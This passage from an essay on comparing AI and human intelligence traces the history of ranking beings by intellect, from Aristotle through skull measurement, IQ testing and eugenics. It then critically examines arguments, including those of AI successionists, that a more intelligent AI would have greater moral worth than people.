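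Others expect lasting differences because AI and people are made so differently. *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, points out that language models learn by predicting text, whereas people have bodies, seek out information and care about what happens to them. It also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of its examples is a word problem about how many kiwis someone picked, which mentions that five of them were rather small. Their size doesn't affect the answer, but irrelevant details like this made every model in a 2025 study do substantially worse.

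The kiwi problem is evidence about older models. The argument from how AI systems are built gives a good reason to expect that an AI's strengths will differ from a person's, but it does not show that any of those strengths must stay below the human level.

Gans's economic model shows how both sides could be partly right. He compares what an AI knows to the pillars of a bridge. The planks between the pillars sag more the longer they are. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pillars cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the whole bridge safer, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and take up 80% of the walk.

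If human reliability corresponds to 3-metre spans, the AI at first beats people on its short spans and loses on its long ones. After the number of pillars doubles twice, its spans are 0.5 and 2 metres, so it beats people everywhere while remaining just as uneven. AI could therefore stay uneven for ever and still outperform people at everything. But this assumes that pillars are added at the same rate everywhere. If Mineault and colleagues are right that progress follows the data, developers may keep adding pillars where there are already plenty, and the longest spans may hardly shrink.

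A fair test of whether the gaps between AI and human abilities will close would start from a fixed list of tasks at which AI now does worse than people. Without a fixed list, people stop mentioning failures that models have fixed and look for new ones, so they will keep reporting gaps as long as any remain, however few. If later models caught up on most of the list without special training for it, that would suggest the gaps will close. If they improved only on the tasks that developers had targeted, and still failed at close variants of them, that would suggest the differences will last.

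If the 80%-to-50% ratio moved towards the human figure in tests under comparable conditions, models would be losing one of their most basic differences from people. If it stayed near 0.2 while the tasks grew from days to months, that difference would have persisted despite a very large increase in ability.

### Humans as the standard

Human abilities look even partly because humans are the standard. Suppose the human level is set at 100 on each of three tasks, and an AI scores 300, 150 and 40. The AI's abilities look uneven, while the human's are even by definition. If the AI's level is set at 100 instead, the human scores 33, 67 and 250 and looks uneven. Someone who took Fable as the standard might find it strange that a professor could immediately see that a website was dull but couldn't read the agendas of 201 local governments in an afternoon.

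The choice of tasks has a similar effect. Freelancers have already completed every project in the Remote Labor Index for pay, so the index can reveal work that people can do and AI can't, but not the reverse.

The rest of the difference seems to be real. When individual people are measured against the human average, as an AI can be, most stay fairly close to it across everyday tasks, apart from savants and some patients with brain damage. People's abilities also correlate, so an employer who sees someone do one job well can reasonably guess how they will do the next. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 with the brand problem made the same kind of guess, but it didn't hold for that system.

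## The history of ranking beings by intelligence

Comparisons of people and AI usually take humans as the standard. Scholars ranked living things in much the same way for more than two thousand years, usually with people like themselves at the top. Slaveholders, colonial governments and courts used such rankings to justify how they treated those ranked lower.

### Aristotle's souls and slaves

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle ranked living things by the powers of their souls, meaning the abilities that make them alive. Plants can feed and grow, animals can also perceive, and humans can also reason. Each rank has all the powers of the one below it and at least one more, so Aristotle could rank by dominance, without weighing one power against another. But this ranking has only a few very large classes.

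The historian Arthur Lovejoy points out in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) that Aristotle didn't believe all organisms could form one ascending sequence. Aristotle saw that one animal could be superior to another in one respect and inferior in another. He also tried ranking animals by how developed their young are at birth, which gave eleven grades with humans at the top.

In *Politics*, Aristotle applied a similar idea to people. He argued that some people, who can follow reasoning but lack reason themselves, are slaves by nature and better off with a master. He also thought men were naturally fit to rule women. Some of his contemporaries objected that slavery was contrary to nature and existed only by law.

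His argument requires that people differ in reason in this way and that those with more of it should rule the rest. It also requires a way to tell who the natural slaves are, which Aristotle didn't have. He admitted that slaves often have the bodies of free men and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. Slaveholders could therefore find reassurance in his theory, even though it couldn't show that any particular slave belonged in slavery.

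In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) notes that Plato proposed a new system, rule by philosophers, while his student Aristotle defended one that already existed. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power mainly by divine or inherited right and valued piety above cleverness. Cave argues that ranking people by intelligence became politically important again in the seventeenth century, because republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest.

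### The great chain of being

Medieval scholars combined ideas from Plato and Aristotle into a picture of the universe as a chain of beings. Lovejoy traces it to three principles:

- Plenitude means that every kind of being that could exist does exist. Plato argued that a good creator would not begrudge existence to anything.
- Continuity means that neighbouring kinds shade into each other without gaps. Aristotle's examples included sea creatures that live attached to rocks and could be either plants or animals.
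- Gradation means that every being has a place in a single order of excellence, from things that barely exist up to God.

Continuity follows from plenitude. If a species halfway between two others is possible, it must exist, and so must the species halfway between it and each of its neighbours. But gradation, the ranking of all beings on a single line, doesn't follow from the other two and was an extra assumption. A complete colour chart, for example, contains every shade and has no gaps, but the shades don't form a line from worst to best.

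According to Lovejoy, most educated Europeans nevertheless accepted the whole picture until the late eighteenth century. In 1745 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet published a ladder of nature with fire, air and water near the bottom and apes and humans at the top.

### From a ladder to a tree

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) replaced the ladder with a branching tree, on which Hodos and Campbell later based their objection to ranking species. It also removed the support for plenitude, because evolution produces only the kinds that happen to arise and survive. Darwin kept the idea of continuity, but only along lines of descent. Small steps link each living species to its ancestors, but there can be wide gaps between living species. Common descent also gives no reason to expect living species to fall into a single order of excellence.

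People kept ranking beings anyway. Darwin wrote himself a note never to use the words "higher" and "lower", but he went on using them. In 1871 he wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was one of degree and not of kind, which is compatible with a single scale but doesn't require one.

Some biologists still call species "higher" or "lower". Of 67,413 papers that 16 leading journals published between 2005 and 2010, 1,287 (1.9%) used phrases such as "lower vertebrates" and "higher plants". The share was 6.1% in *Molecular Biology and Evolution*, whose readers should know the evolutionary tree well. The count may overstate how many biologists believe that species form a ladder, because some of these phrases are conventional names for groups, especially in botany.

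### Measuring skulls

In the nineteenth century, scientists who ranked human races began to look for numerical evidence. The Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton collected about a thousand skulls and measured their capacity by filling them first with seed and later with lead shot. *The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) gives his averages in cubic inches. The table shows four of his five racial groups, with their modern names where these differ.

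| | Seed, 1839 | Lead shot, 1849 |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 87 | 92 |
| Malay | 81 | 85 |
| Native American | 80 | 79 |
| African | 78 | 83 |

Caucasians came first in both sets, while Africans came last in the first and Native Americans came last in the second. Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton equated skull capacity with intelligence. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, notes that Morton's opinions of the races' mental abilities closely matched his ranking of their skulls. Defenders of slavery found the work useful. Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism* quotes an editorial in a Charleston medical journal that called Morton the South's "benefactor".

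The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had published similar measurements in 1836 and drawn the opposite conclusion. He weighed the millet seed that each skull could hold. Mitchell calculated that Tiedemann's European skulls averaged 39.6 ounces and his African skulls 37.2. But individual European skulls ranged from 27.8 to 57.5 ounces and African ones from 25.0 to 54.3. Tiedemann, who never calculated the averages, concluded from the overlapping ranges that the races were intellectually equal, and he condemned the slave trade.

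Morton emphasised average skull capacities and Tiedemann emphasised the ranges, and neither explained his choice. Their measurements couldn't settle their disagreement, because neither man had shown that a larger skull meant a better mind. Lewis and colleagues attribute most of the variation in skull capacity between human populations to climate.

### Galton's grades

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the English scientist Francis Galton tried to rank men by ability. He divided them into grades, from A just above the average up to G, with X for anyone higher still. Lower-case letters marked the corresponding grades below the average. About one man in 4 belonged to grade A, one in 64 to D and one in 79,000 to G.

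Galton calculated these proportions by assuming that ability follows a bell curve, as height does, rather than by testing people. He divided the curve into steps that he assumed were equal, each of which would be about 10 points wide on a modern IQ scale.

Galton then used the grades to compare whole populations. He put Africans about two grades below the English, and the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the English, judging partly by how many famous men each had produced. Fame is a poor measure of ability, because people who can't get an education or publish a book are unlikely to become famous, however able they are. Galton also put other animals on the same scale as humans. He judged that dogs in grade F among dogs were about equal to humans in grade f, and that the best dogs were well above humans in grade g.

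Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving a population by breeding. He believed poor people were poor because they lacked ability, and wanted to discourage them from having children. Cave notes that intelligence testing later became the eugenics movement's main tool for deciding who was fit to reproduce.

### Binet's test and its American users

In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first modern intelligence test, a set of short tasks for identifying children who needed special teaching. They wrote that the test didn't strictly measure intelligence, because mental qualities, unlike lengths, can't be laid end to end. They claimed only an ordinal scale, one that put children in order, and thought this was enough for practical purposes.

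In 1909 Binet protested against the "brutal pessimism" of treating a child's intelligence as a fixed quantity. He recommended exercises to strengthen attention and memory, and thought children who did them became more intelligent.

Binet and Simon reported results as a mental age. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical seven-year-old had a mental age of seven. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided mental age by actual age, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman later multiplied the result by 100, giving this child an IQ of 70. Dividing the ages treats mental age as a ratio scale, a much stronger claim than Binet had made. Terman also expected the tests to reveal "enormously significant racial differences" in intelligence.

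Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, had brought the test to the United States in 1908. He classed adults with a mental age of 2 or less as "idiots", those from 3 to 7 as "imbeciles" and those from 8 to 12 as "morons", a word he coined. In 1913 his assistants tested about 150 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants at Ellis Island, the port of entry in New York, and about four fifths scored in the "feeble-minded" range.

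The immigrants Goddard tested had just crossed the Atlantic in the cheapest class and answered through interpreters, so their low scores were poor evidence of innate ability. Goddard thought deprivation was a more likely cause than heredity. In 1928 he took back much of what he had said about "morons", including the claim that most of them belonged in institutions.

During the First World War, Robert Yerkes and other psychologists tested about 1.75 million American recruits. Men who could read English took a written test called Army Alpha, and the rest took Army Beta, which used mazes, pictures and symbols. White draftees had an average mental age of about 13. Terman had set the normal adult level at 16 from a small sample, so some writers concluded that the average American had the mind of a child. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied in 1922 that this was as silly as saying the average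 mile was three quarters of a mile long. The much larger army sample had shown that Terman's standard was wrong.

The scores had little effect on most soldiers. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the army discharged 0.5% of the men tested, sent about 1.3% to labour or training units, and dismissed nobody because of a test score alone.

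The results had more influence after the war. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used them to rank Europeans by race, with "Nordic" people at the top, and put black Americans below all of them. Immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than 20 years scored about as well as men born there, which suggests that the tests partly measured familiarity with the language and the country. Brigham concluded instead that the more recent immigrants came from inferior stock. He withdrew his racial comparisons in 1930.

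By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Cave lists stricter immigration law among the effects of Brigham's work. But the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein argued in 1983 that the tests had little influence on the Act.

### Sterilisation and *Buck v. Bell*

Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and other states followed. Virginia's 1924 law covered people in state institutions whom officials considered likely to pass on "feeble-mindedness" or mental illness. To test the law in court, officials chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old who had recently given birth to a daughter. She said a relative of her foster parents had raped her. Examiners gave Buck a mental age of 9 and her mother, Emma, a mental age of just under 8. A social worker who saw the baby, Vivian, at about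 seven months thought she was "not quite normal".

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Even by Henry Goddard's classification, Carrie Buck wasn't an "imbecile", because her mental age of 9 made her a "moron". Her daughter Vivian, the third generation, later made the honour roll at school and died of an illness at eight.

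American states had sterilised about 8,500 people by the start of 1928, and the total eventually passed 60,000. Nazi Germany introduced its own law in 1933 and sterilised about 400,000 people. The laws made low intelligence a ground for sterilisation, along with mental illness and epilepsy.

Even if the Bucks' scores had been accurate, the Court would have needed to assume that a state may sterilise people who score badly. According to a blog post in The New Atlantis, people in this period who believed in general intelligence often also believed in scales of human worth, but neither belief logically implies the other.

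### Gould and his critics

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularised much of this history in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He argued that scientists had treated intelligence as a single thing in the head, reduced it to a number and used that number to rank people by worth. He also argued that prejudice had distorted even their data, and Morton was his best-known example.

Gould calculated that Morton's average measurements of skull capacity rose by 5.4 cubic inches for Africans, 2.2 for Native Americans and 1.8 for Caucasians when Morton switched from seed to lead shot. A person can pack seed loosely or tightly, but shot hardly compresses. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed less seed into the African skulls and so made them seem smaller than they were.

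Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls for which Morton had published capacities. They found only seven clear errors in his shot measurements, and the errors didn't favour white people. They also found mistakes in Gould's own calculations. For example, Gould raised the Native American average for 1839 from about 80 cubic inches to 83.8 by leaving out 34 of 144 skulls, mostly because they came from groups with fewer than four skulls.

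Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, replied that the remeasurement did not address Gould's criticism. Gould had always accepted that the shot measurements were accurate. He suspected the seed measurements, and nobody can test those by measuring the skulls again.

Mitchell then found some of Morton's lost seed measurements in handwritten notes. For skulls measured with both seed and shot, the shot measurements averaged 3.4 cubic inches higher for 22 Caucasian skulls and 1.9 higher for five African ones, the reverse of what Gould had expected. Five skulls are too few to prove that Morton was unbiased. But Gould's original comparison was also weak, because it used averages for partly different sets of skulls. Morton had borrowed many of the skulls he measured with seed and never measured them with shot.

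The evidence now counts against Gould's charge that Morton mismeasured the skulls. Mitchell still considers Morton's science biased, because prejudice shaped how Morton interpreted the measurements. Tiedemann drew the opposite conclusion from similar data, which supports Mitchell's view.

Gould's account of the army tests has also had critics. He thought many men had found Beta bewildering, and cited how many scored zero on some of its parts. Warne and colleagues put the average share of zeros at about 5%. That figure comes from men who could read well enough to take Alpha too, so the share may have been higher among those who could not. Warne and colleagues agree with Gould that the men who took Beta received too little explanation, but conclude from the records and from giving the test to modern students that it did measure intelligence.

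### What the history means for AI

Cave argues that the old use of intelligence to justify power still affects how people think about AI. For example, a 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists described everything civilisation offers as a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this leaves out hard work and moral virtue, which earlier generations valued at least as highly. Even Galton thought achievement required zeal and hard work as well as ability.

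Cave also suggests why people fear that superintelligent machines will enslave them. If a culture has long taught that the cleverest should rule, its members will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. On this view, people who owe their status to a reputation for intelligence must either accept that the machines should take their place or give up the principle that gave them that status.

This may explain part of the fear, but Cave doesn't test the idea. People can also worry about advanced AI without thinking that intelligence gives anyone a right to rule. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for instance, concerns only what a machine could do.

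The history also doesn't prove that minds have no single scale. Cave says that political misuse of intelligence doesn't discredit the whole science of measuring it. European empires drew maps to help them conquer other countries, and many of the coastlines were accurate. Morton's racism likewise didn't stop him from measuring skulls well.

The history gives a practical reason to check who chose the tasks on a test and who benefits from the result. But self-flattery doesn't explain every ranking, since Galton put the Athenians above his own nation.

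### Jefferson's Newton and Truth's pint

Some people who accepted the ranking, or granted it for the sake of argument, denied that a higher rank gave anyone greater rights. In the 1780s Thomas Jefferson published his suspicion that black people were less intelligent than white people. The French bishop Henri Grégoire later sent him a book on the achievements of black writers. In his reply of February 1809, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, Jefferson said that he hoped the evidence would prove him wrong, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He pointed out that having a better mind than other people didn't make Isaac Newton the master of their persons or property.

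The example is effective because if superior intelligence gave someone a right to own others, Newton could have owned nearly everyone, including most slaveholders. The argument works whether or not Jefferson's suspicion was correct.

But Jefferson didn't live by this principle. He enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few. He was also less generous in private. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow*, written in October 1809, he mocked Grégoire as credulous and belittled Benjamin Banneker, a black mathematician who had published almanacs.

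Sojourner Truth, who had escaped from slavery in New York, made a similar argument at a women's rights convention in Ohio in 1851. In both surviving versions of her speech, now famous as *Ain't I a Woman?*, she supposes for the sake of argument that a woman's intellect holds a pint and a man's a quart, twice as much, and asks why the woman shouldn't have her pint full.

The version of Sojourner Truth's speech in Robinson's *Account of the Women's Rights Convention*, which a newspaper printed within a month, is probably closer to what she said. The activist Frances Gage published the other version from memory twelve years later and gave Truth a southern dialect, although Truth came from a Dutch-speaking part of New York. In Robinson's version, Truth assures men that women can't take too much, because they can't take more than their pint of intellect will hold. A hostile listener could reply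 that people with less intellect should have fewer rights. In Gage's version, Truth rules out that reply by asking what intellect has to do with the rights of women or black people at all.

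## Whether a higher rank would mean greater moral worth

Jefferson and Truth were answering people who thought that greater intelligence gave some humans a claim over others. The same reasoning could now favour machines over humans. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. All minds fall into one order, from less to more intelligent.
2. AI will rank above people in that order.
3. A more intelligent being has greater moral worth.
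4. So where the interests of AI and people conflict, those of AI should come first.

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. According to step 3, moral status rises with intelligence. Philosophers have reasoned similarly about people. In 1907 Hastings Rashdall argued that the well-being, and perhaps even the existence, of many people he considered racially inferior might have to be sacrificed so that a smaller number of white people could live a higher kind of life.

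### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Critics call people who want AI to take over from humans "AI successionists", as in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Most of these people's arguments differ from the one above.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is often counted among them because of what Elon Musk says about him. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped to found, that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes further testimony that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as AI survived.

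We have only Musk's account of this private conversation, and it supported his side of the lawsuit. Even if it is accurate, Page's argument was about speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species, rather than about intelligence. Someone who opposes speciesism would count human and AI interests equally, but that is no reason to be content with the death of every human.

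The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI, or people augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

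These are all predictions about power, and being more powerful doesn't make a successor morally better, so Sutton needs another argument to show that succession would be good. In the interview he says people should be proud of starting a transition from beings that copy themselves to beings that are designed, and that we can choose whether to see AI as our offspring. He also wants any change to be voluntary. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, in *The future of AI*, describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe.

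Sutton comes closest to the argument from intelligence in remarks that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports. He had asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter, and he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But even if human DNA has no special worth, that doesn't show that intelligence has any.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor". In a feature that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, he describes this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. This standard requires wisdom as well as intelligence. The subtitle of his interview with the British astrophysicist Martin Rees, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", adds consciousness as a condition.

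Others want AI successors for different reasons. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans have absolute value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and suggest that an AI successor might preserve that value if humanity were about to die out. Forethought makes a case for handing important decisions to AI because AI would make better decisions. A patient can leave a decision to a surgeon for the same reason without thinking the surgeon's life is worth more.

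### The first two steps

The argument needs only the part of step 1 that says AI and people can be compared with each other. At present, that comparison depends on how much weight each ability gets. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's index, for example, the best models ranked above every group of people in science, but below experts at unfamiliar puzzles. Step 2 is therefore true of many tasks but not yet true overall.

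This is a weak defence of human interests, because later models might dominate people on any reasonable list of tasks. People who think human lives would matter just as much even then must reject step 3 or step 4.

### What each moral claim needs from the scale

Moral claims about intelligence need different amounts of information from a ranking.

| Moral claim | What the ranking has to show |
|---|---|
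| Every being above a minimum has full moral status | Whether each being is above the minimum |
| This AI counts for more than this person | Which of the two ranks higher |
| AI is further above people than people are above mice | The size of the gaps (an interval scale) |
| This AI counts ten times as much as a person | How many times more intelligent it is (a ratio scale), if worth is proportional to intelligence |

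The first claim, that full moral status requires a minimum of intelligence, depends least on ranking. Only the order close to that minimum would matter, so nobody would have to rank a physicist against an AI if both were clearly above it. In the same way, the attendant at a fairground ride with a minimum height of 1.2 metres doesn't have to know which of two adults is taller.

Measuring moral worth in proportion to intelligence would require a scale whose zero isn't arbitrary, and no current test provides one. Suppose people score 100 on an index like Epoch AI's, AI systems score 150, and a rescuer can save either five people or four AI systems. If worth is proportional to the score, the rescuer should save the AI systems, by 600 to 500. But adding 200 to every score would fit the test results just as well, and the rescuer should then save the people, by 1,500 to 1,400.

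A defender of step 3 could avoid this by giving a worth of 1 to every being that scores below 120 and a worth of 10 to every being that scores above it. That rule needs only the order of the scores. But no intelligence test could show that the higher-scoring beings should have a worth of 10 rather than 2 or 1, so the defender would need a separate moral argument for that number.

If the order of minds is partial, step 3 doesn't apply to some pairs. Suppose a program scores 9 and 4 on two abilities and a person scores 6 and 6. Neither scores higher on both, so neither has greater worth by that rule. But being unranked can't make them equal, for the same reason that the careers in music and law couldn't be equally good. An older version of the program that scores 8 and 3 is also unranked against the person, so both versions would have to equal the person in worth, even though the older one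 has less worth than the newer one. The equality of people and programs would therefore need some basis other than the lack of a ranking.

Dorr and colleagues would say that the program and the person do have an order, but that "more intelligent" is too vague to settle what it is. This doesn't help much in practice. If a rescuer had to save whichever was more intelligent, someone's life would depend on an arbitrary choice about what the phrase means.

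### Equal interests

Peter Singer rejects step 3. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he quotes Jefferson and Truth and extends their point to other species. He argues that similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A slap that would hurt a baby may hardly bother a horse, whose skin is thicker, so slapping the baby is worse. But if a harder blow hurts the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, the two pains matter equally, whatever the horse's intelligence.

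Singer thinks intelligence matters only through its effects on a being's interests. It can increase suffering, since a person who expects a painful experiment will dread it beforehand. It can also reduce suffering, because a prisoner can understand that he will be released, while a captured wild animal can't. Singer also thinks that killing a being with plans for its future is usually worse than killing one without any, because death prevents those plans from being carried out.

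This means that an AI system that could suffer would have interests to consider, while a much more capable one that feels and wants nothing would have none.

Under Singer's principle, beings whose interests count equally may still be treated unequally. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more happiness from resources than anyone else does. Suppose each unit of electricity adds 1 unit of well-being to a person's life and 10 to an AI's, however much each already has. A rule that maximises total well-being would then give the AI all the electricity and the person none. The AI's interests would prevail because it gains more well-being from electricity, not because it is more intelligent.

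Singer could accept this result, since the machine would gain more. But someone would first have to show that it does. Singer's view requires a scale of well-being instead of a scale of intelligence, so they would have to compare the strength of feelings in two very different kinds of mind, using a common unit. That looks even harder than comparing their test scores.

### Equality above a minimum

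In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls explains how people can be equals although their abilities differ. He calls being inside a circle a "range property" of points. The points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.3) are both inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The first is much nearer the centre, but it isn't more inside the circle than the second.

Rawls bases equality on moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of a good life and a sense of justice. Anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, and having more of it brings no further entitlement. On this view, an AI that met the minimum would be people's moral equal, however much more intelligent it was.

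Range properties also don't require the linear model of intelligence. Points on a plane have no single order from lowest to highest, yet each is inside, outside or on the edge of the circle. A minimum for moral status could similarly cover several abilities without any rule for combining them. Rawls's kind of equality would therefore hold even if most minds couldn't be ranked against one another.

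But it is unclear why the minimum should matter so much if differences above it don't matter at all. If the ability to reason gives people their worth, more of that ability might give them more worth.

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Ian Carter argues that respecting people as agents means treating them as opaque, which requires not looking behind their outward dignity to measure how well they reason. An official who questioned voters and gave extra ballots to the wisest would insult the others, even if the official judged them correctly. Carter doesn't extend this requirement to every relationship, since a teacher or a doctor has to assess people's abilities.

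Carter explains why we shouldn't measure people who already qualify, but someone still has to decide who qualifies. We can presume that nearly every adult does, but we can't yet presume this about an AI, so someone would have to examine its capacities. A defender of step 3 could also deny that the measuring is disrespectful, since it would only reveal what each being deserves.

Jeremy Waldron, who discusses Rashdall's view at length in *One Another's Equals* (2017), gives a different reason for ignoring differences above the minimum. He gives the example of New Jersey's laws, which apply equally in Hoboken, at the edge of the state, and in Princeton, near the middle. Location matters here because it determines which laws apply, and distance from the border doesn't affect that. Similarly, Waldron thinks that the capacities to reason, to make moral choices and to love give a being a life of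 its own to lead, and that reasoning better doesn't make that life any more its own. Abilities can still affect who should get a job or a prize.

This answer is more convincing than Carter's because it connects the minimum to something that doesn't obviously come in degrees. It is harder to apply to people who seem to be below the minimum. Infants have the potential to reach it, and Waldron argues that people with profound disabilities also share a human potential that some misfortune has blocked.

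McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, discusses the people for whom this reply is hardest to make, those whose mental capacities and potential are, from birth, no higher than those of the most advanced animals. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but nobody suggests killing a human with lower capacities than a chimpanzee's, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has shown how these beliefs can be consistent if moral status is based on psychological capacities. If something else protects these people, such as belonging to the human species or having human parents, then their worth doesn't come from intelligence.

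### Status in degrees

Shelly Kagan is the leading philosopher whose view comes close to step 3. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), he argues that moral status comes in degrees and that a given amount of well-being counts for more in a being of higher status. One of his arguments starts from the premise that a mouse's life contains far less well-being than a person's. If mice had the same status as people and fairness required us to help the worse off first, we would have to spend enormous resources on mice before helping most humans. Kagan finds this absurd and takes it as evidence that mice have a lower status.

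In Kagan's view, status depends on a range of mental capacities, including abstract thought, self-awareness, emotional depth and the ability to plan and choose for oneself, so a high score in mathematics wouldn't be enough. But combining these capacities into one scale requires weighting them, which is also the problem with a scale of intelligence. If two reasonable weightings rank a person and an AI differently, they will also give different answers about whose interests count for more.

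Kagan accepts that beings far superior to people could have a higher status than people do. The problem with this view is that people also differ in ability. If status were proportional to some measure of capacity, and two patients who needed the last hospital bed measured 110 and 90, the first patient's interests would count 22% more. Nearly everyone would find it monstrous for a hospital to work this way.

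Kagan replies that differences among ordinary adults are small compared with the gap between people and other animals. He also thinks a workable morality should have only a few broad levels of status, with all persons on the same level. This protects the patient who measured 90, but partly because fine distinctions are hard to make and apply, and a reliable test of these capacities would weaken that reason. People with severe cognitive disabilities would have less protection. Kagan gives them some extra status because they could have been persons, but not the full status of a person.

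The graded view also has little support from the cases we know best. Intelligence tests rank humans more reliably than they rank anything else, yet almost no one now infers moral worth from those rankings. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that we don't say people deserve more moral consideration for being more rational or for feeling stronger joys and sorrows. Anyone who infers greater moral worth from an AI's higher rank has to explain why the same inference fails among humans.

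### Beings above persons

One possible explanation is that only very large differences count. Philosophers have considered this when debating whether drugs, genetic changes or brain implants could turn humans into "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons. Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that such a rise in status is doubtful. In his view, a person is a being that can act on reasons, hold others to account and be held to account, and improving these abilities would produce a better person but not a higher kind of being.

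Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies with Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a *strong* threshold changes moral status, but a very large improvement above a *weak* threshold might, even though moderate ones don't. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability but get the same lessons, and there is still a class above them. Likewise, even if all ordinary adults have the same moral status, a higher status could exist.

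Buchanan also asked what a higher status could add, given that it is already wrong to sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. Agar answers with McMahan's view that this protection comes in degrees. It might be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop an accident from destroying a town. If so, there could be beings whom it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save a town.

The hardest problem is to describe what would put a being in the higher class. Agar argues that we should expect to fail. If a mental capacity defines the class, anyone who fully understood that capacity would already have it, at least to some extent. He suggests that we defer to beings who reason better than we do, as weaker mathematicians defer to stronger ones. He expects such beings to find a higher moral status, because rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more, and he thinks it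 unlikely that the series stops with us. Agar compares this to inferring life on other planets from life on Earth, but considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

Three cases are very few, and they don't show that having more of a capacity raises status. Each step from rocks to sheep to persons adds a new kind of capacity, first feelings and then the ability to act on reasons. The series therefore supports, at most, a higher status for beings with a capacity that people lack entirely. Eschwitz also considers such a status possible, and notes that anyone who thinks moral status has several sources has no clear reason to assume that humans have them all.

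Deferring to better minds is also riskier in ethics than in mathematics. Other people or a computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no similar check on a claim that the speaker's own kind matters more. Agar restricts the argument to sincere beings, but sincerity isn't enough, because many slaveholders sincerely believed they were superior.

Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, also thinks that Buchanan's reply to the worry about post-persons fails. But he suggests that the arrival of post-persons needn't make the overall distribution of protection from harm worse, even if ordinary humans were less protected. Buchanan's threshold is still the simpler explanation of human equality. The arguments against it show that a higher moral status is possible, but they give little reason to believe that greater intelligence would bring it.

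### From enhanced humans to AI

The post-persons in this debate start out as humans, keep their feelings and ability to reason, and gain something more. Rocks, sheep, persons and post-persons therefore form a series in which each has everything relevant that the one before it has, as in Aristotle's ranking of souls.

An AI might not fit into the series. If it could reason extremely well but felt nothing, it would have one thing that matters morally and lack another, whereas a sheep can feel but reasons far less well. Neither would surpass the other in both respects, so the pattern that puts persons above sheep wouldn't show whether the AI or the sheep counts for more, let alone put the AI above persons.

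Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the possibility that intelligence may be a reasonable sign of sentience, the capacity to feel, among animals, while an AI's high intelligence may be poor evidence that it feels anything. Similarly, engine noise is a fair guide to speed among petrol cars but a poor one for electric cars, because they work differently.

If intelligence matters for its own sake, an AI system could have a great deal of it in an unfamiliar form, and people might overlook the system's moral status because it makes mistakes that no human would make. Failing at some simple task therefore wouldn't prove that it lacks moral status.

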